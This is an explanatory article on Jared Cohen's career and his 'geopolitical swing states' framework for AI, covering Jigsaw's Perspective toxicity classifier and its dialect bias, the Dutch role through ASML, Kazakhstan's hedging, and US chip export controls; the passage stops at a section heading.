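# Jared Cohen on AI geopolitics and "geopolitical swing states"

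## Cohen's career and his earlier work on technology and power

Jared Cohen is an American businessman and author. He is president of global affairs at the investment bank Goldman Sachs and co-head of its Global Institute, which advises clients on geopolitics and technology. He argues that the United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence but cannot build it alone because they need chips, capital, energy and building sites that other countries control. In his view, this lets those countries bargain with both. Cohen calls the stable and economically important ones "geopolitical swing states".

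Four terms recur in the argument. Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. AI chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), supply compute by doing many calculations in parallel. Data centres are buildings that house these chips and the electrical and cooling equipment they need. Export controls are government rules that restrict the sale of goods abroad, here mainly advanced chips and the machines that make them.

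For most of his career, before he turned to chips and power plants, Cohen wrote about mobile phones and the internet. He expected them to shift power away from governments.

### From the State Department to Goldman Sachs

After earning degrees at Stanford and Oxford, Cohen joined the State Department's Policy Planning Staff, the secretary of state's in-house think tank, in 2006, at 24. Condoleezza Rice hired him, and Hillary Clinton kept him on when most of his colleagues left. He worked on counter-radicalisation, Iran and the wider Middle East, and from April 2009 he helped take technology executives to Iraq, Russia, Mexico, Congo and Syria. That June, as Iranians protested against their presidential election result, he asked Twitter to postpone maintenance that would have interrupted the service. Ryan Lizza later reported in The New Yorker that the request broke President Obama's rule of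 non-interference and infuriated White House officials, while Clinton cited it with pride.

Cohen left government in September 2010 to run Google Ideas, a new unit at Google. He described it as "basically a think/do tank" and said he had drawn much of the model from Policy Planning, as Weintraub reported in *Jared Cohen and Eric Schmidt co-author Foreign Affairs piece* (2010). In 2016 the unit became Jigsaw, a technology incubator with Cohen as chief executive. Its engineers built Project Shield, which protects news and human rights sites from attacks that flood them with traffic, and Outline, which gives journalists safer access to the internet. They also worked with an outside partner to develop the Redirect Method, which used search advertising to steer potential recruits away from the Islamic State. Cohen moved to Goldman Sachs in 2022 and co-founded its Global Institute with George Lee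 in 2023.

### "The Digital Disruption"

Cohen set out his early view in *The Digital Disruption*, an article he wrote with Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, for Foreign Affairs in November 2010. Schmidt and Cohen wrote about "connection technologies", tools that link people to information and to one another. They counted five billion mobile phone users and two billion internet users, and argued that these people were forming communities across borders "that empower citizens at the expense of governments". They expected governments to face "mini-rebellions" by citizens armed with little more than phones. States would remain dominant, in their view, but online they would have to balance their interests against those of companies, activists and individuals.

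Schmidt and Cohen argued that how a country fared would depend on how connected it was and how well it was governed. The large connected powers, among them the United States, the EU's members and China, would manage to regulate the network inside their borders. Weak governments with young, unemployed populations would have the most to fear. Schmidt and Cohen also identified a small "hyperconnected" group, including Finland, Israel and Sweden, with stable economies, fairly strong central governments and strong technology sectors. This group is the essay's closest parallel to Cohen's later swing states, although they valued it for its research spending and did not discuss its bargaining power.

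They did not expect technology to help only democrats. They noted that Iranian officials had set up websites inviting people to post pictures of the 2009 protests, then used the pictures to identify and detain protesters. The Taliban coordinated attacks by phone. Still, the two men thought free-market democracies were best placed to cope, and they saw overregulation of the technology sector as the greatest danger to the internet in those countries. They believed private companies' products were proving more useful to citizens abroad than state-sponsored aid or diplomacy, and that democratic governments should therefore ally with companies and civil society as well as with other governments.

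One of the two people giving this advice ran Google. NDN's review, *Google's Foreign Policy* (2010), agreed with most of their analysis but did not find the "explanation of their own foreign policy" that the reviewer had expected from them.

Schmidt and Cohen had written that in many countries the opposition lacked only the tools to organise and communicate. Patrick Meier, who was writing a dissertation on the subject, objected in iRevolutions' *The Digital Disruption* (2010) that tools do not make up for missing skills, planning or strategy. He argued that successful civil resistance takes meticulous planning and a deliberate sequence of tactics, and that without these, activists could win a string of small battles and still lose overall.

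In February 2011, about three months after the essay appeared, Egyptian protesters who had organised partly on Facebook helped to bring down President Hosni Mubarak. Few governments had seen it coming, as Schmidt and Cohen had predicted. The army took power back in 2013, which supported Meier's argument about what it takes to hold on to the gains.

### The New Digital Age and its forecasts

Schmidt and Cohen expanded the essay into a 2013 bestseller, *The New Digital Age*. Don Tapscott, who writes on business and technology, called it "full of fresh thinking" in a HuffPost piece also titled *The New Digital Age*. In The New Republic's *Eric Schmidt and Jared Cohen*, the critic Evgeny Morozov accused Schmidt and Cohen of stripping their examples of context. For instance, they praised a plan to give tablets to Ethiopian children without mentioning that it followed One Laptop Per Child, a well-known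 failure of the same kind. Such omissions matter in a book of predictions because readers who see only promising pilots will overestimate the odds of success.

More than a decade on, several of the predictions can be checked.

*The New Digital Age*, which Cohen wrote with Eric Schmidt, predicted that some five billion more people would come online. Climate One, a discussion series that hosted them, gave the period as the next decade. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications, estimated that there were about 2.7 billion internet users in 2013 and 5.4 billion in 2023, so the increase was a little over half the forecast. The forecast is more accurate if it meant only that people would live within range of a mobile broadband signal, as about 95 per cent of the world's population did by 2023.

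Schmidt and Cohen also expected governments to break the internet up into national networks, and imagined that some might require foreign users to get a kind of visa. Governments have not introduced such visas, but the internet has fragmented considerably, most visibly in Russia, which passed a "sovereign internet" law in 2019 and blocked Facebook and Instagram in 2022.

They predicted that technology would make revolutions easier to start and harder to finish. The prediction has held up well. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth reported in 2020 that nonviolent mass campaigns had become more frequent in the previous decade than at any time since 1900, but that their success rate had fallen to about a third.

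Cohen and Schmidt's boldest forecast was that China would see some kind of revolution in the coming decades. Schmidt made a similar argument in *Google's Eric Schmidt*, an interview with The Christian Science Monitor. In November 2022, protests against pandemic lockdowns spread through Chinese cities with help from social media, and the government dropped most of its restrictions within weeks. The protests look like one of the mini-rebellions of 2010. The Communist Party remains firmly in power, but the forecast covers decades, so it is too early to call it wrong.

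The specific forecasts have held up better than the general claim behind them, that current network technology "truly favors the citizens". "The False Prophecy of Hyperconnection", an essay on the USC Center on Public Diplomacy's site, quotes that line as typical of the era's uncritical enthusiasm for universal connection and contrasts it with the fake news that spread on Facebook in 2016. By 2025, Freedom House, which scores countries on online rights, had recorded fifteen straight years of decline in internet freedom worldwide.

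Cohen's remarks in the same Christian Science Monitor interview point towards his present work. He wanted to shift the conversation from established autocracies such as China and Iran to places "where the infrastructure does not yet exist", and he observed that only a handful of companies could provide that infrastructure.

### Perspective, an AI system that scored comments

Jigsaw's most widely used product was Perspective, which it launched in 2017 with another Google team. Perspective is an API, a service that other companies' software can call automatically, and estimates how "toxic" a piece of text is. Jigsaw counts a comment as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion.

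The system relies on crowd workers, people paid small sums for short online tasks, to read and rate comments. A machine-learning model then learns which patterns of words go with which ratings. When a publisher submits a new comment, the model returns a score between 0 and 1, which is higher the more the comment resembles those that raters found toxic. The publisher decides whether to hold the comment for a moderator, warn the writer, or let readers filter by score.

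In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the system. They point out that a Perspective score of 0.8 does not mean that 80 per cent of readers would object, nor does it measure how bad the comment is. Jigsaw scaled the scores against a test set that was half toxic, unlike any real comment section. The raters' instructions also differed from the public definition by letting them mark a comment as toxic for rudeness alone, even if it would not drive anyone away.

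The best-known test of its errors concerns dialect. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues took two collections of tweets, of about 25,000 and 100,000, that crowd workers had labelled for offensive or abusive language. They used a separate statistical model to estimate how likely each tweet was to be in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans but not unique to them. Tweets in the dialect were more likely to be labelled "offensive" in the smaller collection (a correlation of 0.42) and "abusive" in the larger one (0.35). The researchers then trained their own classifiers on these labels. The one trained on the smaller collection wrongly marked 46 per cent of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, against 9 per cent of those in white-aligned English.

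Those two percentages describe the researchers' classifier, not Perspective, which they tested separately in December 2018. Perspective's toxicity scores correlated with African American English at 0.31 and 0.45 in the two labelled collections. In random tweets from two further collections, the correlations with the dialect, or with Black authorship, were about 0.06 and 0.04. All four were statistically significant, but the last two are small, and a correlation alone cannot show that a score is wrong, so Sap and colleagues had to assume that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another. Their paired sentences show the error more clearly. Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6 per cent and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same to speakers of the dialect, 95 per cent.

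In their last experiment, they traced part of the cause to the rating process, in which Perspective's raters had seen only the text. They asked crowd workers to judge 1,351 tweets and told some of them the writer's likely dialect or race. Either kind of information lowered the average rating of whether a tweet in African American English could offend anyone from 0.55 to 0.44, on a scale from 0 to 1.

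Jigsaw's chief operating officer, Dan Keyserling, welcomed the research and said that Jigsaw was working with the researchers, as Vanian reported in *Google's Hate Speech Detection A.I. Has a Racial Bias Problem* (2019). Keyserling said that Jigsaw had already reduced other biases, but did not say where its raters came from or whether it would give them more context. Jigsaw later released the individual judgements of almost 9,000 raters on comments that were also labelled for mentions of race, religion, gender and other identities. Cohen promised to "continuously train and retrain our models" to cut bias, in a statement for VentureBeat's *Jigsaw's AI-powered toxic language detector is now processing 500 million requests daily*. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, Nery and colleagues, 2024) tested Perspective alongside four other tools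 and still found dialect bias in most of them.

The retraining also meant that scores from different years could not be compared, because Jigsaw updated the model without version numbers or a full log of changes. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 moved the other way. By then AI developers were also using Perspective to remove toxic text from language models' training data and to grade what the finished models wrote, so the same blind spots affected both steps.

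As of early December 2026, Perspective is in its last weeks. Jigsaw promises in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* to keep the service active until 31 December 2026 and offers users no direct help in moving to another. It cites advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool. Researchers who had built a decade of work on a free service now have to replace it because a single supplier has other priorities. Cohen's current argument is about the same kind of dependence among states.

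### The charge of mixing corporate power and statecraft

Critics of Cohen's Google years objected mainly to the company's closeness to the US government. In a review of *The New Digital Age* that his publisher, OR Books, reproduces, WikiLeaks founder Julian Assange saw in the book an "ever closer union between the State Department and Silicon Valley", which he thought Schmidt and Cohen embodied. According to Assange, the two met in occupied Baghdad and decided there that the technology industry could be a powerful agent of American foreign policy. Morozov mocked the same assumption by proposing a subtitle for the book, "American Machines, American Brains, and American Money", a phrase from an old tribute to the sewing machine.

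Cohen told Stanford's business school that he and Schmidt met in Baghdad in 2009 and came to see a missing connection between Silicon Valley and geopolitics. In the same interview, Schmidt asked the audience to imagine a secretary of state with a "technology arm" that could fix problems such as censorship. When Schmidt announced Jigsaw in 2016, he said its mission was to tackle "the toughest geopolitical challenges". In a July 2012 email later released by the State Department, Cohen told Clinton's team that Google Ideas was about to launch a public map of defections from the Syrian government. He wrote that the map might encourage more people to defect.

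This evidence does not establish the stronger claim that Google Ideas pursued regime change on Washington's behalf. That claim relies on leaked emails in which an executive at Stratfor, a private intelligence firm, speculated as an outsider about Cohen's trips to the Middle East and official backing for them. The Syria email is better evidence. It shows a Google executive sharing a plan with former colleagues in government and hoping for a political effect that they also wanted. But it does not show that they commissioned or directed the project, because shared aims and personal ties would be enough to explain the email.

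The replies have been brief. Cohen said at the outset that he had not designed Google Ideas to pool all of Google's resources and take on global challenges. Keyserling told VentureBeat that Jigsaw's mandate was to help people and foster open societies, and that it charged nothing for its tools. Schmidt told ABC News in 2014 that Assange was "very paranoid" and that Google had never collaborated with the National Security Agency, but surveillance was a different accusation. None of the three replies answers the NDN reviewer's 2010 question about what a company should do when its interests, its users' and its government's diverge.

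Press reporting gives a reason to doubt that Jigsaw was very effective. In 2019, current and former employees described to Motherboard poor leadership, retaliation against people who complained and a failure to keep staff, especially women engineers and researchers. Some said the unit had done little to improve the internet. In early 2023, after Cohen had left, Forbes reported, citing anonymous former employees, that layoffs had cut the team of about 50 by a third to a half.

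### A turn back towards states

Cohen's emphasis began to change while he was still at Google. In *The Rules of the Brave New Cyberworld*, Cohen and William Burns, a former deputy secretary of state, still described power as diffusing and fragmenting, but they also wrote of renewed rivalry among great powers and wanted governments to adapt the traditional tools of statecraft to the digital age (Burns and Cohen 2017). Cohen went further in a 2020 Foreign Affairs article with Richard Fontaine, who runs a Washington security think tank. They argued that several autocracies had understood sooner than the democracies that technology was central to geopolitical competition, and that the United States had mostly reacted to China's progress in AI, 5G networks and quantum communications. They proposed a "T-12", a group of advanced democracies that would coordinate technology policy. Its members would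 be states, whereas the alliances Cohen had wanted in 2010 reached well beyond governments.

By late 2023, Cohen's account centred on the rivalry between the United States and China. In CNN's *How Goldman Sachs is navigating a more turbulent world*, he said that the centre of gravity in geopolitics had moved from the Middle East to Washington and Beijing, and that "everything else is a tributary to that". He named generative AI, which produces text, images or code, as the other great force acting on markets. He listed superpowers, middle powers and geopolitical swing states as the players in the international system, but not the connected citizens he had written about in 2010. He said these states' influence depends on their economies, armed forces, diplomacy, history and reputation.

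## Geopolitical swing states: the framework and its use for AI

Cohen introduced the term in *The rise of geopolitical swing states*, a May 2023 essay for the Goldman Sachs Global Institute. He took it from American presidential elections, in which a few states that either party can win decide the outcome. Geopolitical swing states choose their side issue by issue. Cohen defines them as relatively stable countries that have global agendas independent of Washington and Beijing, and the will and means to carry them out.

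Cohen expected such countries to favour multi-alignment, which means keeping close ties with rival powers at once and working with each for a different purpose. He contrasted this with the Cold War, when a country could join the American camp, join the communist one or try to stay out of both. India was his main example of multi-alignment. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, India bought discounted Russian oil, and its imports from Russia rose by almost 400 per cent. Over the same period, it signed technology and defence agreements with the United States and drew closer to the West through the Quad, its partnership with the United States, Japan and Australia.

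### Four kinds of swing state

Cohen sorted the countries into four categories and stressed that they overlap. Some have an advantage in a critical part of a supply chain. Taiwan makes the world's most advanced chips, for example, and Chile has 26 per cent of the world's lithium reserves. Others, such as Vietnam and Mexico, can attract factories that companies want to move closer to home or to politically safer countries. Vietnam had just overtaken the United Kingdom as America's seventh-largest trading partner.

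The Gulf monarchies and Norway qualify because they have ample capital and invest it abroad for strategic ends. Norway has 5.4 million people and a sovereign wealth fund of more than $1.4 trillion. The remaining category is developed economies, such as Germany and France, whose leaders pursue a global vision "within certain constraints". Saudi Arabia fits more than one category, since it has oil, capital and a strategic location.

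In Cohen's view, a country needs more than natural resources to be a swing state. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has the world's largest deposits of cobalt, which battery makers need, but he gave it "little hope" of reaching its geopolitical potential in the medium term because of conflict, humanitarian crises and corruption. Chinese firms were extracting the cobalt and stood to gain instead. He was more hopeful about Guyana, which had recently found up to 11 billion barrels of oil, if its government set transparent rules for spending the revenue.

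Events have since made the Congolese case less clear. In February 2025, while rebels held eastern Congo's main cities, the government suspended cobalt exports. It replaced the ban with quotas that October, and the price of cobalt more than doubled over the year. In December 2025 the government signed a minerals partnership with the United States. A weak state can evidently still use a chokepoint if it produces most of the world's supply. But it may not be able to turn higher prices and a new partner into lasting influence, and on that point Cohen's emphasis on stability still seems right.

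### How rivalry becomes leverage

In the framework, the United States and China both want to set the rules of the world economy, so each tries to win over countries that have something it lacks, or at least to keep them away from its rival. This gives the countries leverage, because they can withhold what they have, delay it or demand something in return. Too much pressure might push a country towards the other side, so both powers have to tolerate some choices they dislike. The country can therefore side with Washington on one issue and Beijing on the next.

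A country loses its leverage if the power that needs it can find another supplier or build its own industry within a few years. Even a sole supplier may have little room to bargain if it depends on that power for its defence. The power must also believe that the country could turn to the rival.

Cohen explicitly stated one condition, that the United States and China must not let their rivalry become "all-out war", because countries would then choose according to survival rather than preference. He also thought swing states would have unusual room for manoeuvre as long as tensions between the two powers kept getting worse. Together these claims imply that leverage grows with the rivalry up to some point and then collapses, but the essay gives no way to tell how near that point is. Cohen warned that the swing states' power might prove "unsustainable, or even fleeting", and he did not think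 they could drive the global agenda by themselves.

### Two versions for AI

Seven months later Cohen and George Lee, his co-head at the institute, applied the framework to AI in *The generative world order* (2023). They wrote that governments had a few years at most, which they called the "inter-AI years", to shape the technology before norms and standards became hard to change. They named eight countries they thought would matter most besides the two superpowers.

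The eight states had different strengths. Taiwan made 90 per cent of the leading-edge chips that advanced AI needs, by Cohen and Lee's figures. The United Kingdom ranked third in private AI investment and had just persuaded the United States and China to attend its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The United Arab Emirates had no chip industry, but it had bought thousands of advanced chips and developed Arabic-language models. Israel had attracted $3.2 billion of private AI investment in 2022. India had a vast population and a digital identity system covering more than 1.4 billion people.

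The new criteria dropped suitability for relocated factories and added the power to regulate, which let the European Union qualify as a bloc, although Cohen and Lee thought it led on rules and lagged on innovation. A larger change was that the criteria no longer considered behaviour. In May 2023 Cohen had defined swing states partly as countries that choose issue by issue. The AI criteria cover only what a country has and whether its government can carry out a strategy, so a country that always sides with Washington could meet all of them.

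Goldman Sachs produced a third version in December 2026, in a report on "AI swing states" that it shared exclusively with the news site Axios, according to Zapponini's article *Non solo Cina e Usa* (2026) for the Italian site Formiche. The Chinese financial news site 中财网 also summarised the report, in *高盛报告：AI繁荣有望催生新型地缘政治权力玩家* (2026). Both articles credit the bank and name no individual authors, so the report is evidence of how Goldman Sachs now uses the idea, but not necessarily of Cohen's own view.

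| Version | What gives a country weight | Countries named |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen, May 2023 | Supply-chain advantage; suitability for relocated production; capital to invest abroad; a developed economy with a global vision | Many, including India, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Vietnam, Mexico, Saudi Arabia, Norway, Germany and France |
| Cohen and Lee, December 2023 | Economic or regulatory power; distinctive AI technology and talent; companies at supply-chain chokepoints; a clear AI strategy with the will and capital to pursue it | UK, UAE, Israel, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan, India |
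| Goldman Sachs, December 2026 | Industrial gatekeepers | Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan |
| | Builders of capacity | UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Australia |
| | Innovation hubs | UK, France, Canada, Israel |
| | Sources of demand | India, Brazil, Indonesia |

The list has doubled to sixteen countries, including all eight from 2023. The biggest addition to the theory is demand. Goldman's analysts expect the AI build-out to be the most expensive in history. Its products will eventually need paying customers, and a government with a large market can set terms for entry. India used this power in June 2020, when it banned 59 Chinese apps two weeks after a deadly border clash. Cohen and Lee had cited this case in 2023.

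According to 中财网, the bank's analysts expect countries with sovereign wealth to gain bargaining power if private funding for AI dries up, but those countries could end up subsidising idle data centres if demand falls short. The analysts also warn that economic leverage may not bring political autonomy, and that countries without strategic AI resources or infrastructure could become "AI deserts". High-income countries have 77 per cent of the world's data centre capacity and low-income countries less than 0.1 per cent.

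Those warnings correct a weakness of the earlier versions, which covered how countries gain leverage more than how they lose it. The AI swing states have only "a brief window of opportunity" to turn the world's dependence on them into lasting influence, in a phrase Zapponini quotes in Italian. Cohen and Lee had made much the same point three years earlier about the period they called the inter-AI years.

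### What "swing" means for the Netherlands

The Netherlands is on all three lists, mostly because of ASML, a company that makes lithography machines. These machines project the pattern of a circuit onto a silicon wafer. ASML's most advanced models use extreme ultraviolet light, whose very short wavelength allows finer patterns. Only ASML makes these models, which cost $330 million or more each, according to Cohen and Lee. Chipmakers need them to produce the best AI chips, so ASML is an example of what the economist Rebecca Patterson (2026), in *AI's Economic Winners*, calls "narrow but critical points of leverage".

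The mechanism has not worked in full for the Dutch government, which has sided with Washington on the most important machines rather than bargaining with both powers. ASML has never delivered an extreme ultraviolet machine to China. Reuters reported in January 2020 that the Dutch government had held back the export licence for one after a long American lobbying campaign. In 2023 the Netherlands joined US-led controls and began requiring licences for some of ASML's older machines as well.

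The Netherlands did have a say over timing. Cohen and Lee cite a finding by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that roughly eight months passed between the Dutch announcement and the start of the controls. Chinese companies used the interval to order much more foreign chipmaking equipment. In September 2024 the Dutch government extended its licensing to two more of ASML's older models. The United States had already restricted their sale under its own rules, so the extension returned the licensing decision to the Dutch government.

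Several dependencies explain why it did not go further. ASML develops the light source for its best machines in San Diego, and the United States claims legal authority over some foreign goods that contain American technology. The Netherlands also relies on NATO for its defence. In *The Complicated Stakes of the AI Race Between the U.S. and China* (*TIME*, February 2026), Cohen pointed out that ASML needs German and Japanese components too, and concluded that no country can become entirely self-reliant in AI. Germany and Japan therefore also have some control over the Dutch chokepoint.

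An American swing state can go to either party, but the Netherlands was never likely to supply China's chip industry with its best machines against American wishes. It could decide only how far and how soon to go along with the controls. That still matters, since Washington could not easily have imposed the controls alone and had to negotiate with The Hague for months to get them. But this is an ally's influence over a shared policy, so calling it "multi-alignment" is misleading.

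### Allies and earlier ideas

The same problem affects much of the framework. Five of the sixteen AI swing states belong to NATO, and Japan, South Korea and Australia have defence treaties with the United States. Taiwan and Israel depend heavily on American weapons. Taiwan could hardly align with Beijing on security, because Beijing claims the island as its territory.

Cohen's definition allows allies of a great power to be swing states. He wrote in 2023 that swing states had become more demanding and flexible "whatever their shared interests with one great power or another". His example was Germany, which was sending weapons to Ukraine as a loyal NATO member while making engagement with China a top priority. He called this "a form of multi-alignment". But almost every rich country trades heavily with China and relies on the United States for security. If that is enough to qualify, the label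 is no longer useful for predicting which countries might change sides.

The term's meaning has varied. A CNBC article on Cohen's views about data centres, carried by NBC Los Angeles in November 2024, treated Canada, Australia and France as partners, separate from the geopolitical swing states. The 2026 report classes all three as AI swing states.

The breadth may partly reflect Cohen's audience. He addressed his 2023 essay to multinational businesses as well as governments, and investors need to know about any country whose policy could affect a supply chain, whether or not it is an ally. He also describes democracies as free to choose and hopes they will choose Washington. In the *TIME* article, he wrote that America's success was in the interest of the whole democratic world, "from the most populous nation to the least".

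The "pivotal state" is one of two older ideas that were narrower than Cohen's. In 1996 Robert Chase, Emily Hill and Paul Kennedy argued in Foreign Affairs that the United States should concentrate its aid on nine such states, including Mexico, Egypt, Pakistan and Indonesia. These were large developing countries whose collapse could destabilise their regions. Cohen quotes their definition, which he came to through South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, who had declared his country a global pivotal state. Chase, Hill and Kennedy worried about what would happen if a fragile country failed, which is nearly the reverse of Cohen's interest in what a stable one can demand.

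Daniel Kliman and Richard Fontaine came much closer in 2012 with "global swing states", a term they also borrowed from American elections. Fontaine and Cohen co-wrote the 2020 article on technology alliances. Kliman and Fontaine chose Brazil, India, Indonesia and Turkey, four large democracies with growing economies and important locations that had not decided how far to support the existing international order. They wanted Washington to win that support. In Cohen's framework, countries choose mainly between two rival powers, and a country may choose differently on chips, oil and defence.

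Cohen's main addition was to count economic bottlenecks as much as size. This brings in the Netherlands and Norway, which Kliman and Fontaine would have left out. For AI it is clearly an improvement, since the Netherlands has only 18 million people but is home to a company that nobody can replace. The drawback is that Cohen dropped the requirement that a country be undecided. A stricter version could keep both tests, requiring a country to have something hard to replace and a record of siding with each power on important questions. India and the United Arab Emirates would pass, while the Netherlands and Japan would probably fail.

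### Does a supplier give its government control?

A country may be unable to use a chokepoint on its own soil. Cohen and Lee listed "world-leading companies that give them control over critical chokepoints" among their criteria, which does not distinguish a company's power from its government's. Liu and Turobov (2026) separate the two in *AI supply chain country report*, a study for the Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge. They divide the AI supply chain into 137 elements and record whether a country is linked to each through a company headquartered there or through production on its territory.

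The number of positions in the chain linked to a country's companies can differ widely from the number on its territory. Swiss companies are linked to nine positions, but activity in Switzerland accounts for only one. Vietnamese companies are linked to one position, while Vietnam's territory hosts four, including chip assembly and testing. Liu and Turobov conclude that neither connection by itself establishes government control. A government may be unable to direct what a home company does in its factories abroad, and a foreign owner can often move its production elsewhere.

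ASML is close to the best example for Cohen's argument, because its headquarters and main factory are both in the Netherlands. Even so, the Dutch government's power comes from its export licensing law. It can stop ASML from selling to China, but it would find it much harder to make the company sell to a buyer that Washington opposed. Vietnam has much less leverage, as do countries that only host foreign-owned data centres.

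Liu and Turobov also compared these positions with 117 policy and regulatory documents. They found that governments tend to name familiar end products, such as large language models, and to overlook the materials, packaging and networking equipment behind them. In some countries, what the government holds and what its policy names "are two different lists". This finding is in tension with Cohen's 2023 claim that swing states know their power and use it consciously, because a government cannot bargain with a position it has not noticed.

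Newman's Fortune commentary *The table Carney wants a seat at?* (2026) goes further and argues that private firms, not states, are writing the rules of the AI era. Cohen and Lee partly conceded this in 2023, observing that the leading edge of AI was coming from companies, not countries. The Dutch licences suggest that Newman's claim is too strong, since ASML lost sales it wanted to make, though states seem better at blocking a company's business than at directing it.

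### Kazakhstan joins both sides

Kazakhstan, which was on neither of Cohen's 2023 lists, is the most direct recent test of multi-alignment. In June 2026 its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, went to Washington to join Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains. Three weeks later he was in Shanghai, where Kazakhstan became a founding member of China's World AI Cooperation Organization, as the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Everyone is hedging* (2026).

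Kazakhstan meets the requirements of Cohen's mechanism: it has critical minerals and cheap electricity, and both the United States and China have courted it. Its government signed a deal worth up to $10 billion, involving the American chip designer Nvidia, to build a "data center valley". Chinese direct investment reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025, according to local officials, and Xi Jinping met Kazakhstan's president in July 2026 to expand cooperation.

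Yet the Associated Press called Kazakhstan a rare example, and experts told its reporters that countries may not be able to choose freely for much longer. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, said the country was in a "very precarious spot". The US State Department has said that countries cannot be trusted partners in Pax Silica while "substantively engaging" in initiatives that promote a competing vision. China has made no such demand in public. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution attributed the difference to China still having to build a coalition, whereas the United States already has a network of allies.

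Kazakhstan has so far kept both memberships, which supports Cohen's argument. But if the State Department enforces its rule, countries will lose the freedom to choose issue by issue long before an all-out war, which is when Cohen said they would lose it.

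## The US–China contest and the prospects for AI governance

Countries such as Kazakhstan have room to bargain because neither the United States nor China is sure of winning. Cohen's account of the contest begins before generative AI. In the Goldman Sachs podcast *How AI could impact geopolitics*, recorded in November 2024, he said that the United States had started with a three-decade lead in technology and that the competition had "kind of ended in a tie". He blamed asymmetries that mostly favoured China. He gave no examples, but an obvious one is that China blocked Google, Facebook and Twitter while the Chinese-owned app TikTok gained more than 100 million American users.

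Generative AI then "gave the US a lifeline", in Cohen's words, because China faced three handicaps. Its developers could not get enough advanced chips, the national firewall discouraged them from training models on the whole internet, and the government's rules for models were "incredibly restrictive". Cohen and Lee had made much the same case in December 2023, writing that China faced an uphill battle "for now".

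### The chip controls

Language models generally improve as developers add training data, computation and parameters (the adjustable values inside a model). Large training runs take thousands of AI chips, and American companies design nearly all the best ones. Washington could hope to slow every large Chinese training run by restricting that one product. Controls on chipmaking machines would keep China from producing a substitute. In *Global Institute Dialogues* (2025), the China scholar Elizabeth Economy told Cohen's institute that the aim was to prevent or at least delay China's access to the chips.

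The first controls, issued on 7 October 2022, covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, whose slower connections made them legal to sell in China. On 17 October 2023 the Commerce Department removed connection speed as a criterion, which brought both chips under the controls, and tightened the rules on chipmaking tools.

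Cohen and Lee reported that US semiconductor exports to China fell from $6.4 billion in the first eight months of 2022 to $3.1 billion in the same months of 2023. The drop is weak evidence about AI because the figures cover every kind of chip and 2023 was a poor year for the whole industry. They also exclude processors that Nvidia designs in California but ships directly from factories in Asia. In August 2023, the Financial Times reported that Chinese internet companies had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips.

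The same paper cited Huawei's Mate 60 Pro as counter-evidence. Huawei had begun selling the phone with a main processor made by SMIC, a state-owned Chinese chipmaker. SMIC used foreign machines it already owned and a 7-nanometre process, the same generation as the one used for Nvidia's A100. Cohen and Lee called the phone a significant breakthrough that showed the controls' shortfalls. But they put China two generations behind the best chips and doubted that it could produce them in volume at an acceptable cost. Large AI chips are also harder to make than phone processors, because a bigger piece of silicon is more likely to contain a defect.

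Later evidence strongly supports their doubts about volume. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. In February 2026 Cohen cited estimates that China's output of leading-edge AI chips was 3 per cent of the American total and that the best American chips were five times as powerful. China has more computing power than this suggests because it also has imported chips. In *The AI Balance of Power*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, Segal puts China's share of global GPU cluster performance at 15 per cent in May 2025, against about 75 per cent for the United States.

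DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, showed how much a Chinese developer could do with a limited supply of chips. In December 2024 it released V3, which it had trained on 2,048 H800s. It put the cost of the final training run at $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips. Its reasoning model R1 followed in January 2025 and roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and coding tests. In *A Cold War Model for AI* (2025), Hendrycks and Cohen's old collaborator Eric Schmidt called R1 a sign of "a dangerous inflection point".

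Cohen had partly anticipated this. In the November podcast he said that "necessity drives innovation" and that Chinese developers were attempting an "efficiency renaissance", although he thought it was still only an impressive research story. Chinese developers still faced a real chip shortage. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

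Cohen also predicted on the podcast that each American administration would be tougher on China than the last. That prediction has failed for chips. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to fit the 2023 limits, and in July it allowed them again. That December Trump said Nvidia could sell China the far more powerful H200 if the US government received a quarter of the proceeds. In January 2026 the Commerce Department changed its rules to consider such sales case by case, but it continued to bar sales of the newer Blackwell chips.

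One reason for the retreat is that China has chokepoints too. It answered the early controls by restricting exports of gallium, germanium and graphite. In October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. It suspended those controls for a year when Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a truce. Cohen wrote in February 2026 that the American chip restrictions had been "tightened and loosened repeatedly" but had so far constrained China's AI industry.

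Beijing has also become less eager to buy American chips. Paul Scharre, who studies military technology, warned in TIME in April 2023 that the controls could help China's chipmakers by sending them customers. He wanted to keep Chinese commercial companies dependent on American technology, which Washington could then threaten to withhold. In 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip, and Jensen Huang, the company's chief executive, said Nvidia's share of China's advanced chip market had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. China's leaders seem willing to accept slower progress now in return for a chip industry that Washington cannot cut off.

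### Censored data and strict rules

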